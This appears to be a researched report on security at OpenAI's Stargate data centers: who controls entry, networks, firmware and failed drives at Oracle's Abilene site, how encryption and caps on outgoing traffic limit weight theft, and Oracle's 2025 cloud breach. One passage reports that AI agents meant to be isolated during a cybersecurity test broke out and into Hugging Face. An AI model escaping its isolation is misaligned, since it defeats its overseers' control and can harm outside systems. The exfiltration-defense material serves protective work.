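Suppose a server in a finished hall fails while OpenAI is training a model. Oracle hasn't published its repair procedure for Abilene, so the steps below combine common industry practice with what is known about the companies' roles:

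1. OpenAI's software stops using the server. Oracle takes it out of service and assigns the repair to one of its technicians.
2. The technician uses a badge to enter the building and then the hall. Oracle's door system records both entries.
3. The technician shuts down the server, disconnects its cables and cooling hoses, and slides it out of the rack. In one of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each server is a tray with four GPUs.
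4. The technician removes the storage drives, records their serial numbers and locks them in a container. Oracle is responsible for them unless its contract gives OpenAI custody.
5. Oracle, or a disposal company it hires, erases or shreds the drives and records which ones it destroyed.
6. Oracle decides whether to repair the rest of the tray on site, return it to the manufacturer or scrap it.
7. Oracle installs a replacement, tests it and returns the server to OpenAI.

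Oracle's recruitment of technicians and of managers with server hardware experience is consistent with Oracle performing the first three steps. One of those managers is responsible for "the physical site in Abilene", according to Oracle's job posting *Sr. Data Center Manager*. Oracle's role in the last four steps is an inference from its ownership of the chips.

The drives need the most care because they keep their data for years without power, while a server's working memory normally loses its contents soon after the power goes off. A server that answers users' requests may store a complete model on its drive so that it can restart quickly. During training, a drive is more likely to hold part of a checkpoint, so a thief might need many drives to assemble the whole model. Encryption makes a stolen drive much less useful if the keys are stored elsewhere.

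Erasing a working drive is usually easy, but a broken one may not respond to the erase command even though a specialist could still read its memory chips. Shredding is safer in that case, but Oracle can't return a shredded drive under warranty, so large buyers often negotiate the right to keep failed drives and still get replacements.

A dishonest technician could try to swap the drive for a blank one of the same model before shredding. If the same person also recorded the serial numbers, the paperwork would falsely list the original as destroyed. Oracle can make this harder by having a second employee scan each drive at the rack and again at the shredder. It could also shred drives inside the building instead of sending them to a disposal company.

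OpenAI could require a certificate for every destroyed drive or send an employee to watch. A certificate takes little effort, but it is only as reliable as the person who fills it in. An employee's account would be better evidence, but the employee would have to be available whenever Oracle destroyed drives, which could be every day. OpenAI could instead keep custody of the locked containers and have its staff watch the shredding once a week.

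### Who would control entry at an SB Energy site

OpenAI has a stronger legal position at the sites it leases from SB Energy than at Abilene. As the building tenant, it normally has the right to keep other people out, subject to the landlord's rights of entry. At Abilene, Oracle has that right, and OpenAI has only the rights it negotiated with Oracle.

SB Energy would most likely control the campus gates, the power and cooling rooms, and building repairs. Because SB Energy plans to leave the servers to its customer, OpenAI or a compute operator it hires would control the server hall doors, the racks, and the removal and destruction of drives. SB Energy's technicians would still have to enter the halls to maintain the racks' cooling and power.

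Other companies will have people nearby too. In Ohio, Kirkland & Ellis describes Nvidia as the "exclusive AI compute infrastructure provider", so Nvidia's engineers will probably need access to the halls, at least during installation. SB Energy doesn't expect to own or operate the gas plant meant to power the campus. A SoftBank affiliate outside its corporate group is developing the plant on adjacent federal land, according to SB Energy's prospectus, as quoted by Latitude Media. Any security rules in OpenAI's lease would bind SB Energy, but not automatically the plant's staff.

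Published summaries of the prospectus don't include lease terms on keys, guards, escorts or background checks. Renaissance Capital's excerpt mentions leases and service level agreements, and Quartr's summary mainly covers finances and what SB Energy will deliver. Companies generally have to file their most important contracts with a prospectus but may redact sensitive parts. Any entry clauses would most likely be in the leases or in separate security rules that the leases refer to. The clearest published right of entry for the Ohio campus is in Nvidia's guarantee template and covers only Nvidia's own equipment.

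Service level agreements could make those clauses hard to negotiate. If SB Energy has to pay OpenAI when the cooling fails, it will want its technicians to reach a broken pump immediately, but OpenAI may want them to wait for an escort. The companies could excuse SB Energy from payment while its technicians wait, but then OpenAI would bear the cost of the delay. OpenAI could instead keep escorts on site at all hours, which would be expensive but would avoid most of the conflict.

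SB Energy's first site for OpenAI is under construction. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists a $470 million data center in Burlington, in Milam County, with four data halls and a loading dock, which is probably part of OpenAI's site. Salute advertised for guards to control the gates at a construction site in Burlington, without naming the client (*Data Center Construction Security Officer*). If this is the same project, SB Energy or one of its contractors has probably hired the same guard company that worked on a construction site in Abilene.

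The state filing gave an expected completion date of October 15, 2026, but SB Energy still had no data center in operation on November 19. The delay gives OpenAI more time to inspect the building before installing servers. In Ohio, OpenAI could have working servers beside a construction site for about four years, from 2028 to 2032, much longer than at the original Abilene campus. As the tenant, OpenAI can negotiate rules for separate gates, contractor checks and handovers before the first building opens.

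## Who controls the networks and the software that manages the servers

An intruder doesn't have to enter the building to reach the servers, because several networks lead to them. At Abilene, Oracle, OpenAI and Crusoe seem to share control of those networks:

| Network | What it carries | Likely controller at Abilene | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster network | Data passing between chips | Oracle for the switches and cables, OpenAI for much of the routing | Both companies have described the design |
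| Management network | Commands that start, configure and wipe servers | Oracle | Oracle's general design for OCI |
| Outside links | Traffic to the internet and other data centers | Oracle for the equipment, OpenAI for the rules on its own traffic | Oracle's general design and OpenAI's stated practice |
| Facility network | Readings and commands for cooling, power, cameras and doors | Crusoe for power and cooling, Oracle for doors and cameras | Inferred from who seems to run the equipment |

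The main evidence about the management network and the outside links is a paper by Oracle (2024) on the security of OCI, the newer of its two cloud platforms. Oracle published the paper before Abilene had any servers, with a disclaimer that it doesn't commit the company to any feature. Abilene probably follows the same general design, but Oracle hasn't published the details.

### The cluster network

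The chips in a training run exchange results after every step, so one slow transfer can delay them all. To reduce these delays, OpenAI spent two years developing a network protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. It uses MRC at Abilene, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026).

With MRC, the sending server's network card chooses the route for each packet of data, which the switches do in an ordinary data center. The card spreads one transfer over hundreds of paths and writes the full route into each packet's address. The switches just follow a fixed table that engineers load at installation. When a packet goes missing, the card stops using that path and resends the packet along another.

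MRC therefore moves much of the control from Oracle's switches to the servers that OpenAI rents. Oracle normally supplies the routing software and the network cards' firmware (built-in software), but it lets "key customers" write their own, according to Oracle's *Introduction* to the network. Oracle says that both the routing software and the firmware at Abilene are based on the MRC specification, so OpenAI is probably one of those customers.

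*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft run these networks. A monitoring program on every server tests the links continuously, which lets a small team look after several supercomputers. During one training run on 75,000 GPUs, monitoring detected a switch that had stopped forwarding data, and training continued while the switch restarted.

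The paper has no authors from Oracle and doesn't name the sites. One of its clusters may be at Abilene, because it has the same GB200 chips and splits each network card into four links, which Oracle also gives as an example of its design. But the cluster could instead be at one of Microsoft's Fairwater data centers, which also use MRC. If it is at Abilene, OpenAI's staff may operate the switches from day to day while Oracle owns and repairs them.

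Neither company has disclosed whose staff can log in to the switches at Abilene. Anyone who can log in can usually set a switch to copy passing traffic for troubleshooting, and that traffic can include parts of a model's weights.

Encryption would protect that traffic, but it is unclear whether the companies use it here. Oracle requires its teams to encrypt all data in transit, including customers' data. But Oracle doesn't mention encryption in its introduction to the Abilene network, and many operators of AI clusters don't encrypt internal traffic, to avoid slowing the chips.

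The cables between buildings are the part of the network most exposed to outsiders. Crusoe has said the Abilene campus will connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single network, and Oracle says the design covers campuses with a two-kilometer radius. At about 50,000 GPUs per building, a 75,000-GPU run there would need at least two buildings, so its data would travel through cables outside the server halls, possibly beside construction areas. Oracle encrypts traffic on the private fiber between separate OCI data centers and could do the same between buildings on one campus.

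### The management network

Oracle can control a server even when its main processor is off. Each server has a second, much smaller computer on its motherboard, called a baseboard management controller. Through this controller, Oracle can restart the server, begin a firmware wipe or change its network settings. The controllers have their own network, separate from the one customers use.

According to Oracle, this management network accepts commands only from the "core services enclave", a protected part of OCI that also contains the systems for logins, encryption keys and audit records. The controllers can't communicate directly with other servers, so someone who breaks into one server shouldn't be able to use the management network to reach another.

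The enclave is a more serious target, because an intruder there might be able to restart or wipe thousands of servers. Oracle's employees need explicit permission to enter it. They must also connect through a private network and use a physical security key to reach OCI's production systems. Oracle logs all administrative access and periodically reviews who still needs it.

These are sensible precautions, but Oracle's own staff grant the permissions and review the records. OpenAI could ask Oracle to require approval from an OpenAI employee before anyone changes firmware on a server that OpenAI is using.

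Oracle keeps a separate enclave for each cloud region, a group of data centers it manages together. It hasn't disclosed how it groups the Stargate campuses into regions. If several campuses share a region, one break-in could affect them all. If each campus is its own region, an intruder in one campus's enclave would have to get through further security checks to reach another's.

### How Oracle rents out a whole server

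Oracle rents out whole physical servers, called "bare metal", as well as shares of a server. It offers its GB200 racks as bare metal, and OpenAI most likely rents the Abilene servers this way too.

Carne, in *First principles*, a post on Oracle's engineering blog, describes what happens to a bare-metal server:

1. Before a customer gets the server, Oracle cuts its power to clear the working memory. When the power returns, a security chip that Oracle designed starts before almost everything else.
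2. The security chip erases the management controller's firmware and installs a copy that it has checked. It does this with electrical signals, so malicious firmware already on the controller can't interfere.
3. The controller replaces the firmware that starts the main processor. Oracle's tools then erase and replace the firmware on the network cards, drives and GPUs.
4. If any part of the wipe fails, Oracle keeps the server out of use until its security team has investigated.
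5. When a customer requests a server, Oracle tells a separate device, the "cloud control computer", which networks and storage that server may use. It then starts the server.
6. The customer runs its own software on the server. The cloud control computer carries the server's network traffic and enforces the customer's rules about where it may go.
7. When the customer gives up the server, Oracle wipes it again and returns it to stock.

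While OpenAI rents a server, it controls everything from the operating system up, including the administrator accounts. Oracle's *Security Overview* therefore assigns more responsibility to customers who rent a whole ("bare-metal") server than to those who share one. Oracle's *Configure an HPC Cluster Stack to Deploy NVIDIA AI*, a guide for US government customers who rent similar GPU servers, says they have full control over software versions, administrative access and encryption keys.

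Oracle controls the security chip, the management controller, the cloud control computer and the standard firmware. OpenAI can still change some firmware during the rental, because customers asked to be able to and Oracle decided to erase their changes afterward instead of blocking them. An intruder in OpenAI's systems might use this access to alter a network card's firmware. OpenAI may keep the same servers for years, so the altered firmware could stay in place that long before Oracle erases it. OpenAI could ask Oracle to erase changes regularly during the rental and after every repair.

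Carne says that no Oracle-managed code runs on a bare-metal server and that after the final wipe the customer's data is "inaccessible even to OCI". The first claim means that an Oracle administrator has no ordinary login to OpenAI's servers. But the cloud control computer inspects the packets that pass through it, so it could read anything OpenAI sends through it unencrypted. OpenAI also depends on Oracle to protect the standard firmware, which starts before OpenAI's operating system, and the system that checks that firmware.

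Oracle is combining the network card and the cloud control computer into one device on some newer servers. Oracle says that separate devices handled each packet twice, which limited speed. It also says that the combined device has separate sections for the customer and for Oracle. Isolation therefore depends more on the design of one chip. None of the server types that Oracle lists for the combined device has GPUs, and Abilene probably still uses separate devices.

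Under the same general rules, Oracle staff may not take a failed drive containing customer data out of its data hall. They must put it in a secure bin there until Oracle demagnetizes and shreds it. Demagnetizing doesn't erase the flash drives used in AI servers, so Oracle relies on shredding to destroy the data on those. Oracle has disclosed less about how it handles failed drives at Abilene in particular.

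Oracle's security team watches for attacks on OCI's own systems but not inside the servers that customers rent. If an intruder logged in with an OpenAI engineer's password and began collecting model files, OpenAI would be responsible for detecting it.

### Links to the outside world

A packet leaving an OCI server normally goes through the cloud control computer first. This computer checks whether the packet is going to another of the customer's servers, an Oracle service or the internet, and blocks it if the customer's rules don't allow it. Because the computer is separate from the server, an intruder who takes over the server can't turn the rules off from there. Someone who takes over OpenAI's administrator account with Oracle might be able to change the rules.

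Traffic to the public internet then passes through gateways in what Oracle calls the public edge network, which Oracle manages. A customer can also rent a private line to its offices or to another cloud company. OpenAI could use one to move data between Abilene and Microsoft's data centers, so that less of its traffic crosses the internet.

OpenAI described its own network rules in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* in 2024, before it used Abilene. Its research systems blocked outgoing connections by default and allowed only approved destinations. OpenAI used private links where it could, to keep that list short.

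### The facility network

If Crusoe runs the power and cooling controls at Abilene and Oracle runs the doors and cameras, the facility network has two operators. Neither has published how it separates its part from the other's, or from the networks that connect the servers.

The main risk here is that an intruder stops a training run by shutting down the pumps. Government-backed attackers make this risk more serious because they have the time and skill to study building controls. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US policy group, writes in *Data center security standards for AI* that protecting these systems becomes more important when the attackers are government-backed.

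In 2026 the US standards agency NIST released a first draft of security guidance for AI data centers, covering threats and basic ways to reduce them, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Until NIST finishes the guidance, OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe have to adapt general standards for office computers, industrial equipment and ordinary data centers.

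AI training also gives the companies a reason to connect the facility network to the servers. Araujo and colleagues write that large training jobs have to start slowly to avoid destabilizing the power grid. The simplest way to coordinate this is to share power readings with the software that runs the jobs. But a connection that also carried commands could give an intruder in the cooling system a route to the servers. Industrial sites often avoid this with a one-way link that can only send readings out.

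At the SB Energy sites, OpenAI could use its leases to set rules for any connection between SB Energy's power and cooling controls and the networks that serve the computers.

### What encryption protects

Whether encryption protects OpenAI from its operator depends on who holds the keys and on what is happening to the data at the time:

| State of the data | Who holds the keys | What the operator could still learn or obtain |
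|---|---|---|
| Stored on a drive | Oracle by default, or OpenAI if it manages its own | Everything if Oracle holds the keys; otherwise file sizes and times of use |
| Moving over a network | The machines at each end | Who is communicating, when, and how much they send |
| In use, without confidential computing | Nobody, because the data is unencrypted | The weights themselves, through altered firmware or physical access to memory |
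| In use, with confidential computing | The processors and GPUs | When the chips are busy, and possibly more with physical access |

Oracle encrypts its main storage services by default. This protects against someone who steals a drive, but not against an Oracle administrator who has access to both the data and the keys. OpenAI can guard against such an administrator by encrypting each checkpoint before it reaches Oracle's storage and keeping the key in its own system. The servers still need the key to load the checkpoint, so OpenAI has to get it to them without exposing it to Oracle.

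Confidential computing addresses this problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on recent Nvidia chips. The processor encrypts the customer's part of its memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has. The GPU starts in a protected mode, and the hardware encrypts the links from the processor to the GPU and between GPUs.

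Before sending any weights, the customer has each chip return a signed report on its firmware and settings, a process called attestation. The customer compares the reports with the values it expects and releases the decryption key only if they match. If Oracle or an intruder had loaded altered firmware, the check should fail and the weights should stay encrypted.

Older chips offered less protection. On Nvidia's H100, the GPU's own memory and the links between GPUs were unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The next generation, Blackwell, was meant to fix both problems. Abilene's GB200s are Blackwell chips, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI can use full confidential computing on them:

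- Ubuntu's *Enable confidential computing* lists the OCI servers that support the technology. All use AMD processors, and none is a GPU server.
- Nvidia's *Supported platforms*, a list for one way of packaging confidential software, includes the B200, a related Blackwell GPU, but only with AMD or Intel processors. The GB200 has an Nvidia processor and isn't on the list.
- A user on Nvidia's developer forum asked whether missing support on a small desktop chip also applied to the GB200. The reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* was that the problem was specific to the small chip, which implies that the GB200 can support confidential computing in some form.
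- VentureBeat describes Nvidia's later Vera Rubin system as the first to protect a whole rack, including its processors, GPUs and the links between them.

OpenAI probably doesn't have rack-wide protection at Abilene, though Oracle and Nvidia could have given OpenAI features they don't offer publicly. OpenAI has a better chance of getting that protection in Ohio, where the first buildings should open in 2028 and will use newer Nvidia chips.

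The data centers would still need physical security even with full confidential computing. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against attacks that require physical access to the machine, according to SecurityWeek.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2024 and what it has done since

In May 2024, before it agreed to use Abilene, OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which called for six security measures. The first two were trusted computing for AI chips and the isolation of networks and tenants. The other four were stronger data center security, audit programs designed for AI, the use of AI for cyber defense, and continuing research with backup defenses.

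According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, OpenAI wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reached a GPU, and only authorized GPUs to be able to decrypt them. It also wanted AI systems to be able to work offline, and isolation strong enough that a flaw in the cloud company's systems couldn't compromise a customer's work. The first two measures would have dealt with much of the problem that OpenAI now has at Abilene.

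OpenAI has since adopted some of the more ordinary protections. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet California and EU rules, says the company encrypts the weights of unreleased models in storage and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access, and limits outgoing connections by default. OpenAI doesn't mention encrypting weights while chips are using them, though it calls its list of protections incomplete.

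OpenAI still seems to be working on trusted chips. Its *Hardware Platform Security Architect* advertises a job that includes matching partners' hardware to OpenAI's trusted-computing requirements. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that OpenAI's hardware chief called for secure execution in processors and AI chips, and for emergency shutdown switches for whole clusters. This suggests that OpenAI's suppliers don't yet provide everything it wants.

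In a security statement for its program of data centers in other countries, OpenAI promised that "no individual or entity" would get access to its models without its direct approval. Under its general rules, Oracle decides which of its employees may use the management network. The two policies are compatible if OpenAI's contract gives it a say in that decision, or if OpenAI doesn't count control of a server as access to the model on it. That narrower definition of access would make the promise much weaker.

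In summer 2026, OpenAI found that its own AI agents could also break its isolation from the inside. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that agents supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused work in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It added controls meant to ensure that one compromised program can't reach the internet by itself.

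OpenAI had only begun applying some of these rules by August 18, and a significant number of jobs were still on hold. It didn't name the data centers involved. The changes should make it harder for an intruder to send weights out of OpenAI's own systems, but they don't limit what someone with Oracle's management tools could do.

### Why a cap on outgoing traffic helps

A model's size makes it hard to steal over a slow connection. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and stores each in two bytes. The file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the time needed to send it is its size divided by the connection's speed:

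| Outgoing speed | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

At the top speed, the theft could finish before anyone read the first alarm. At 1 gigabit per second, a security team would have most of a working shift to notice the theft and disconnect the link. These times assume that the thief gets the whole connection. If legitimate traffic uses half of it, the theft takes twice as long.

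Limiting the total amount of data sent can stop a theft that a speed limit would only delay. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data center, nobody can steal more than that over its networks, whatever method they use. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to send the example model. A less precise copy, perhaps a quarter of the size, would still take 50 days.

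Limits like these are practical because a model's answers are much smaller than the model. The same paper notes that text also compresses better than weights, so a data center can send text answers under a tighter cap. Pictures and video need a higher cap. Training needs little outgoing traffic because most of the data stays inside the cluster, where files move far faster. The servers that Araujo and colleagues describe have four 800-gigabit network cards each, so one server could in theory send the example model to its neighbors in five seconds. The cap therefore has to be at the edge of the data center.

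At least one of OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic, introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such limits with a rule that every message leaving a server must be a reply to one that came in. The paper also proposes checking whether the model would really have produced those replies, since a thief could hide pieces of the weights in them.

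At Abilene, OpenAI could cap the volume of outgoing data in its own software, and its default limits on outgoing connections may already include such a cap. This would be easy to adjust, but an intruder with enough control over OpenAI's systems could remove it. Oracle could enforce a cap at its gateways, where an intruder in OpenAI's servers couldn't change it. The companies could also install external cables and equipment that can't carry data faster than a chosen rate. That cap would be the hardest to remove remotely, because someone would have to change the hardware. Neither company has disclosed whether Abilene has any such cap.

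OpenAI would need exceptions, because when it releases a model trained at Abilene, it normally has to send the weights to Microsoft's data centers. At 1 gigabit per second, that would take 4.4 hours for a model the size of the one in the example. OpenAI may also want to back up checkpoints elsewhere. OpenAI and Oracle could keep a faster private line for these transfers and open it only when named employees of both companies approve. A thief would then need help or stolen credentials from both companies.

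The cap would also have to cover every network that leaves the site. If it applied only to OpenAI's traffic, an intruder with access to Oracle's management or storage systems might send the weights out through Oracle's connections. Oracle would need to cap those connections and let OpenAI or an auditor see how much data leaves through them.

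## Oracle's 2025 cloud breach: what happened and what the company said

In early 2025 an intruder broke into servers that Oracle's customers used to log in to its cloud services and copied user names, encrypted passwords and other credentials. Oracle first denied any breach of "Oracle Cloud". It later told customers that a hacker had reached two obsolete servers outside OCI, the platform that runs the computers at Abilene.

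Oracle also has an older platform, Oracle Cloud Classic, which security firms often call Gen 1; they refer to OCI as Gen 2. Much of the dispute is about whether a breach of Gen 1 counts as a breach of Oracle Cloud. Oracle doesn't appear to have published a technical account of the intrusion, so most of the details come from the hacker, security firms and unnamed sources.

### The intrusion

The fullest timeline is in CybelAngel's *Our Investigation of the Oracle Cloud Data Leak [Flash Report]*. CybelAngel, a security firm, relied on an unnamed source who described what Oracle had told the people affected:

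1. By January 2025 the intruder was inside a shared identity service, which checks who users are when they log in. The way in was a Java flaw from 2020.
2. The intruder installed malware and a web shell, a small program that accepts commands through a web page.
3. The malware searched the database of Oracle's identity management system and copied data from it.
4. Oracle noticed a possible breach in late February and began an internal investigation.
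5. The intruder demanded a ransom in early March, and Oracle removed the intruder at about that time.

Other accounts differ on the date and the flaw. According to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerages, the hacker told the security news site BleepingComputer that the breach happened around mid-February. CloudSEK, another security firm, talked to the hacker and suspected a 2021 flaw in Oracle Access Manager, Oracle's login software. Thomson, a reporter at The Register, wrote that Oracle had forgotten to patch it. Under either explanation, the flaw was several years old.

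The best public evidence of the break-in is a text file containing the hacker's email address. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, captured the file on March 1 on login.us2.oraclecloud.com, an Oracle login server. Claburn (2025), also of The Register, writes that only an intruder or a rogue insider could have put it there. The file shows that someone could write to the server, but not how much data that person copied. If CybelAngel's source is right about the dates, the file was still publicly visible after Oracle had started investigating.

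The archived copy disappeared after a removal request, though another copy remained at a slightly different address. Security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Jake Williams alleged that Oracle appeared to have requested the removal to hide evidence. The request doesn't prove concealment, since website owners can have ordinary reasons for making one, but the removal made Oracle's denial harder for customers to check.

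On March 20 a user called "rose87168" offered the data for sale on BreachForums, a site where criminals trade stolen information. The account was 15 days old. The seller claimed to have 6 million records from more than 140,000 cloud tenants. After failing to get $20 million from Oracle, the seller offered the data to others for money or zero-day exploits, which are ways of attacking flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The seller also offered to remove a company's records for a fee.

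Security firms and the seller described several kinds of credentials:

- encrypted passwords for single sign-on (SSO), which lets a person use one login for several services
- passwords from an LDAP directory, a common type of database for user accounts
- Java KeyStore files, which hold cryptographic keys and certificates
- keys for Oracle's Enterprise Manager, which administrators use to manage other Oracle systems
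- OAuth2 keys, which let one program use another without a person logging in

The totals of 6 million and 140,000 come from the seller. FINRA described the victim list as 140,000 domain names, so a company with several domains could appear more than once. The seller released a sample of 10,000 lines, in which CloudSEK found data from more than 1,500 organizations. The Record's *CISA warns of potential data breaches caused by legacy Oracle Cloud leak* reports that at least three customers told news outlets their information was in the leak. The breach therefore very probably affected well over a thousand organizations, but nobody outside Oracle has confirmed the figure of 140,000.

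SecurityWeek's *Oracle Confirms Cloud Hack* reports that the hacker also released a long video that appears to show an internal Oracle meeting. If the video is genuine, the hacker obtained more than a database of users. But the video doesn't show where the recording was stored, so it isn't good evidence that the hacker reached other Oracle systems.

### What Oracle told the press and its customers

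CloudSEK published its first findings on March 21 and sent Oracle a confidential report the same day. Oracle's public denial followed within hours. What it told customers privately over the next few weeks was quite different:

| Date in 2025 | Audience | Oracle's account |
|---|---|---|
| March 21 | The press | "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud", and no Oracle Cloud customer had lost data |
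| By April 2 | Some customers, in private calls | A hacker had stolen old login details from a system last used in 2017 |
| April 7 | Customers, by email | A hacker had published user names from "two obsolete servers" outside OCI |
| April | Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication | "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud (OCI)" |

Bloomberg reported the private calls on April 2. Oracle also told some customers that the FBI and the security company CrowdStrike were investigating, according to Reuters' *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen*. In a post reproduced in Security Boulevard's *Oracle Hack* (2025), Beaumont wrote that several customers had contacted him about these calls and that Oracle would "not write anything down". Customers that Oracle hadn't called therefore had only its public denial to rely on for nearly two weeks.

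In a firmer and more specific email on April 7, Oracle wrote that nobody had entered an OCI customer's environment, viewed or stolen OCI customer data, or interrupted an OCI service. It added that the hacker had not exposed usable passwords, because those on the two servers "were either encrypted and/or hashed". Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach* quotes the email at length. Oracle also forwarded the email to at least one trade publication, whose report CISO2CISO republished.

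There is a reasonable case for Oracle's approach. If the intruder never entered OCI, announcing a breach of "Oracle Cloud" would have alarmed many customers whose data was safe. Companies often disclose little during police investigations, partly because early findings can be wrong. Oracle's claims about OCI were also clear enough that one confirmed theft from OCI would have disproved them.

Critics objected mainly to how Oracle described the part of the incident it admitted. CyberInsider reported that Oracle had acknowledged unauthorized access to a legacy system but wouldn't call it a breach. Oracle's *Information Security Incident Response* is broader, defining a security incident as an event that Oracle has determined causes actual or potential loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in systems or data it manages. The theft of user names from Oracle's servers seems to fit this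 definition, although Oracle decides what counts.

### CISA's alert

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defense agency, issued an alert on April 16. CISA said it knew of public reports of "potential unauthorized access to a legacy Oracle cloud environment", but that the scope and impact were unconfirmed. It didn't endorse the hacker's numbers or Oracle's account.

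CISA was most concerned about credentials that people had reused on other systems or written into scripts and software templates. An administrator who resets employees' passwords might forget one stored inside a program. CISA advised organizations to reset affected users' passwords, search their code for stored credentials, watch login records and require a second form of identification that resists phishing.

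FINRA took a similar position. It emailed brokerages whose domain names were on the seller's list but couldn't confirm that the breach had affected Oracle's services. Industry groups that share threat information also wanted more details from Oracle. Jonathan Braley of IT-ISAC, the technology industry's group, told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA's alert gave members a credible report to use "as we all await details from Oracle". Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC, the equivalent group for health care, said Oracle had not accepted an invitation to brief the group's members.

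### Whether "Oracle Cloud" included the older platform

In its April email, Oracle treated "Oracle Cloud" as another name for OCI. By that definition, its March denial was true as long as the intruder stayed out of OCI, which is why Computing called Oracle's position "technically true". But Oracle had not given that definition in March, when most readers would have taken "Oracle Cloud" to mean any cloud service that Oracle ran. Oracle later added "(OCI)" to an almost identical sentence, which made the statement more accurate and suggests that the first version was too broad.

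CloudSEK set out to establish that the login server was a working part of Oracle's cloud, and not a test machine with invented users. It found three kinds of evidence:

- A script from an official Oracle account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, used the server to get access to Oracle's cloud marketplace.
- Setup guides from two other companies, OneLogin and RainFocus, told people to use the server when connecting to Oracle services.
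- Five companies' domains appeared both on the hacker's list and in public files or manuals that referred to the server.

Old scripts and manuals can stay online for years, so they are better evidence that real customers had used the server than that they still used it in 2025. Customers' own statements are stronger evidence. According to FINRA, several organizations on the list told Hudson Rock, a firm that tracks stolen credentials, that the data was genuine and came from an Oracle Cloud production environment.

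When Techzine reported on Oracle's email, the company had not clarified whether the two obsolete servers belonged to Oracle Cloud Classic. CybelAngel's source, who described them as Gen 1 servers, and Beaumont both linked them to Classic. "Oracle rebadged old Oracle Cloud services to be Oracle Classic," Beaumont wrote, and accused the company of choosing its words to avoid responsibility. Thomson described Classic as "still-active". If Beaumont and Thomson are both right, Oracle's denial of a cloud breach excluded a cloud platform that it still ran.

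Beaumont also pointed out that Oracle entirely managed the affected services. Customers could choose their own passwords, but they couldn't patch the login server or take it offline. Calling the server obsolete therefore doesn't shift any responsibility for its security to them.

There is much less evidence against Oracle's claim that OCI itself was safe. CyberInsider argued that the hacker's access to addresses ending in oraclecloud.com complicated the claim, but two platforms can share a domain name without sharing servers. CybelAngel's source also said that the affected Gen 1 servers had no connection to Gen 2. This seems to have come from Oracle, so it isn't independent confirmation. But neither CybelAngel nor CloudSEK published evidence of an intruder inside OCI.

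Oracle told Cybersecurity Dive that no OCI customers "have experienced a breach or lost any data". This is doubtful even under Oracle's own definition, because a company that used both OCI and the older service would be an OCI customer that had lost data if the hacker took its credentials from the older one. The April email doesn't have this problem because it refers to "OCI customer data" rather than OCI customers.

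### How old the data was

Old credentials are less dangerous because people change their passwords and leave their jobs. The published accounts put the newest data anywhere from 2017 to 2025:

| Age of the system or data | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|
| System last used in 2017 | Oracle's private calls with customers |
| At least 16 months old, so no later than about the end of 2023 | CybelAngel's source, describing Oracle's findings |
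| Some credentials from 2024 | A person who spoke to Bloomberg |
| Some data from late 2024 and 2025 | Computing's description of the leak; the hacker also claimed to have data from 2025 |

The first two claims both trace back to Oracle, but they are hard to reconcile, because a system that nobody had used since 2017 shouldn't contain records from 2023. Oracle may have meant that it stopped selling the service or moved most customers off it in 2017, while the login server kept running for the remaining customers. CloudSEK found that the server had been active about 30 days before its analysis, which fits this explanation.

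Dates in a database can also be misleading, because a system might update a record automatically when an administrator changes a setting, even if the user's password is ten years old. The hacker also had a reason to exaggerate how recent the data was, since recent credentials sell for more. But Bloomberg's source gave a date of 2024 separately from the hacker's claims, so there is fairly good support for at least some of the data being from that year. The evidence for 2025 is weaker because it depends more on samples the hacker chose to release.

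Oracle said nobody had used the system since 2017. If even one record from 2024 is genuine, the server was still receiving information seven years later. Most of the 6 million records could still have been as old as Oracle said.

### Whether the passwords were usable

Oracle's argument depends on how it had stored the passwords. Encryption scrambles a password so that someone with the right key can recover it. Hashing runs the password through a calculation that nobody can simply reverse, so an attacker has to guess the password, hash the guess and compare the results. A computer can test common passwords quickly, but a long random one may be practically impossible to find.

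The hacker's behavior supports Oracle on this point. SecurityWeek's *Oracle Faces Mounting Criticism as It Notifies Customers of Hack* reports that the hacker admitted being unable to crack the passwords and offered other criminals some of the data in exchange for help. Someone who could already log in to thousands of companies' accounts would have had little need for that help.

Max Solonski, a security expert who obtained a copy of Oracle's email, replied that somebody else might still crack the passwords. Once the data was on sale, Oracle couldn't control who tried or how much computing power they used. Solonski also noted that user names could be customer data. A criminal who knows a person's user name, employer and email address can write a more convincing message asking for the password.

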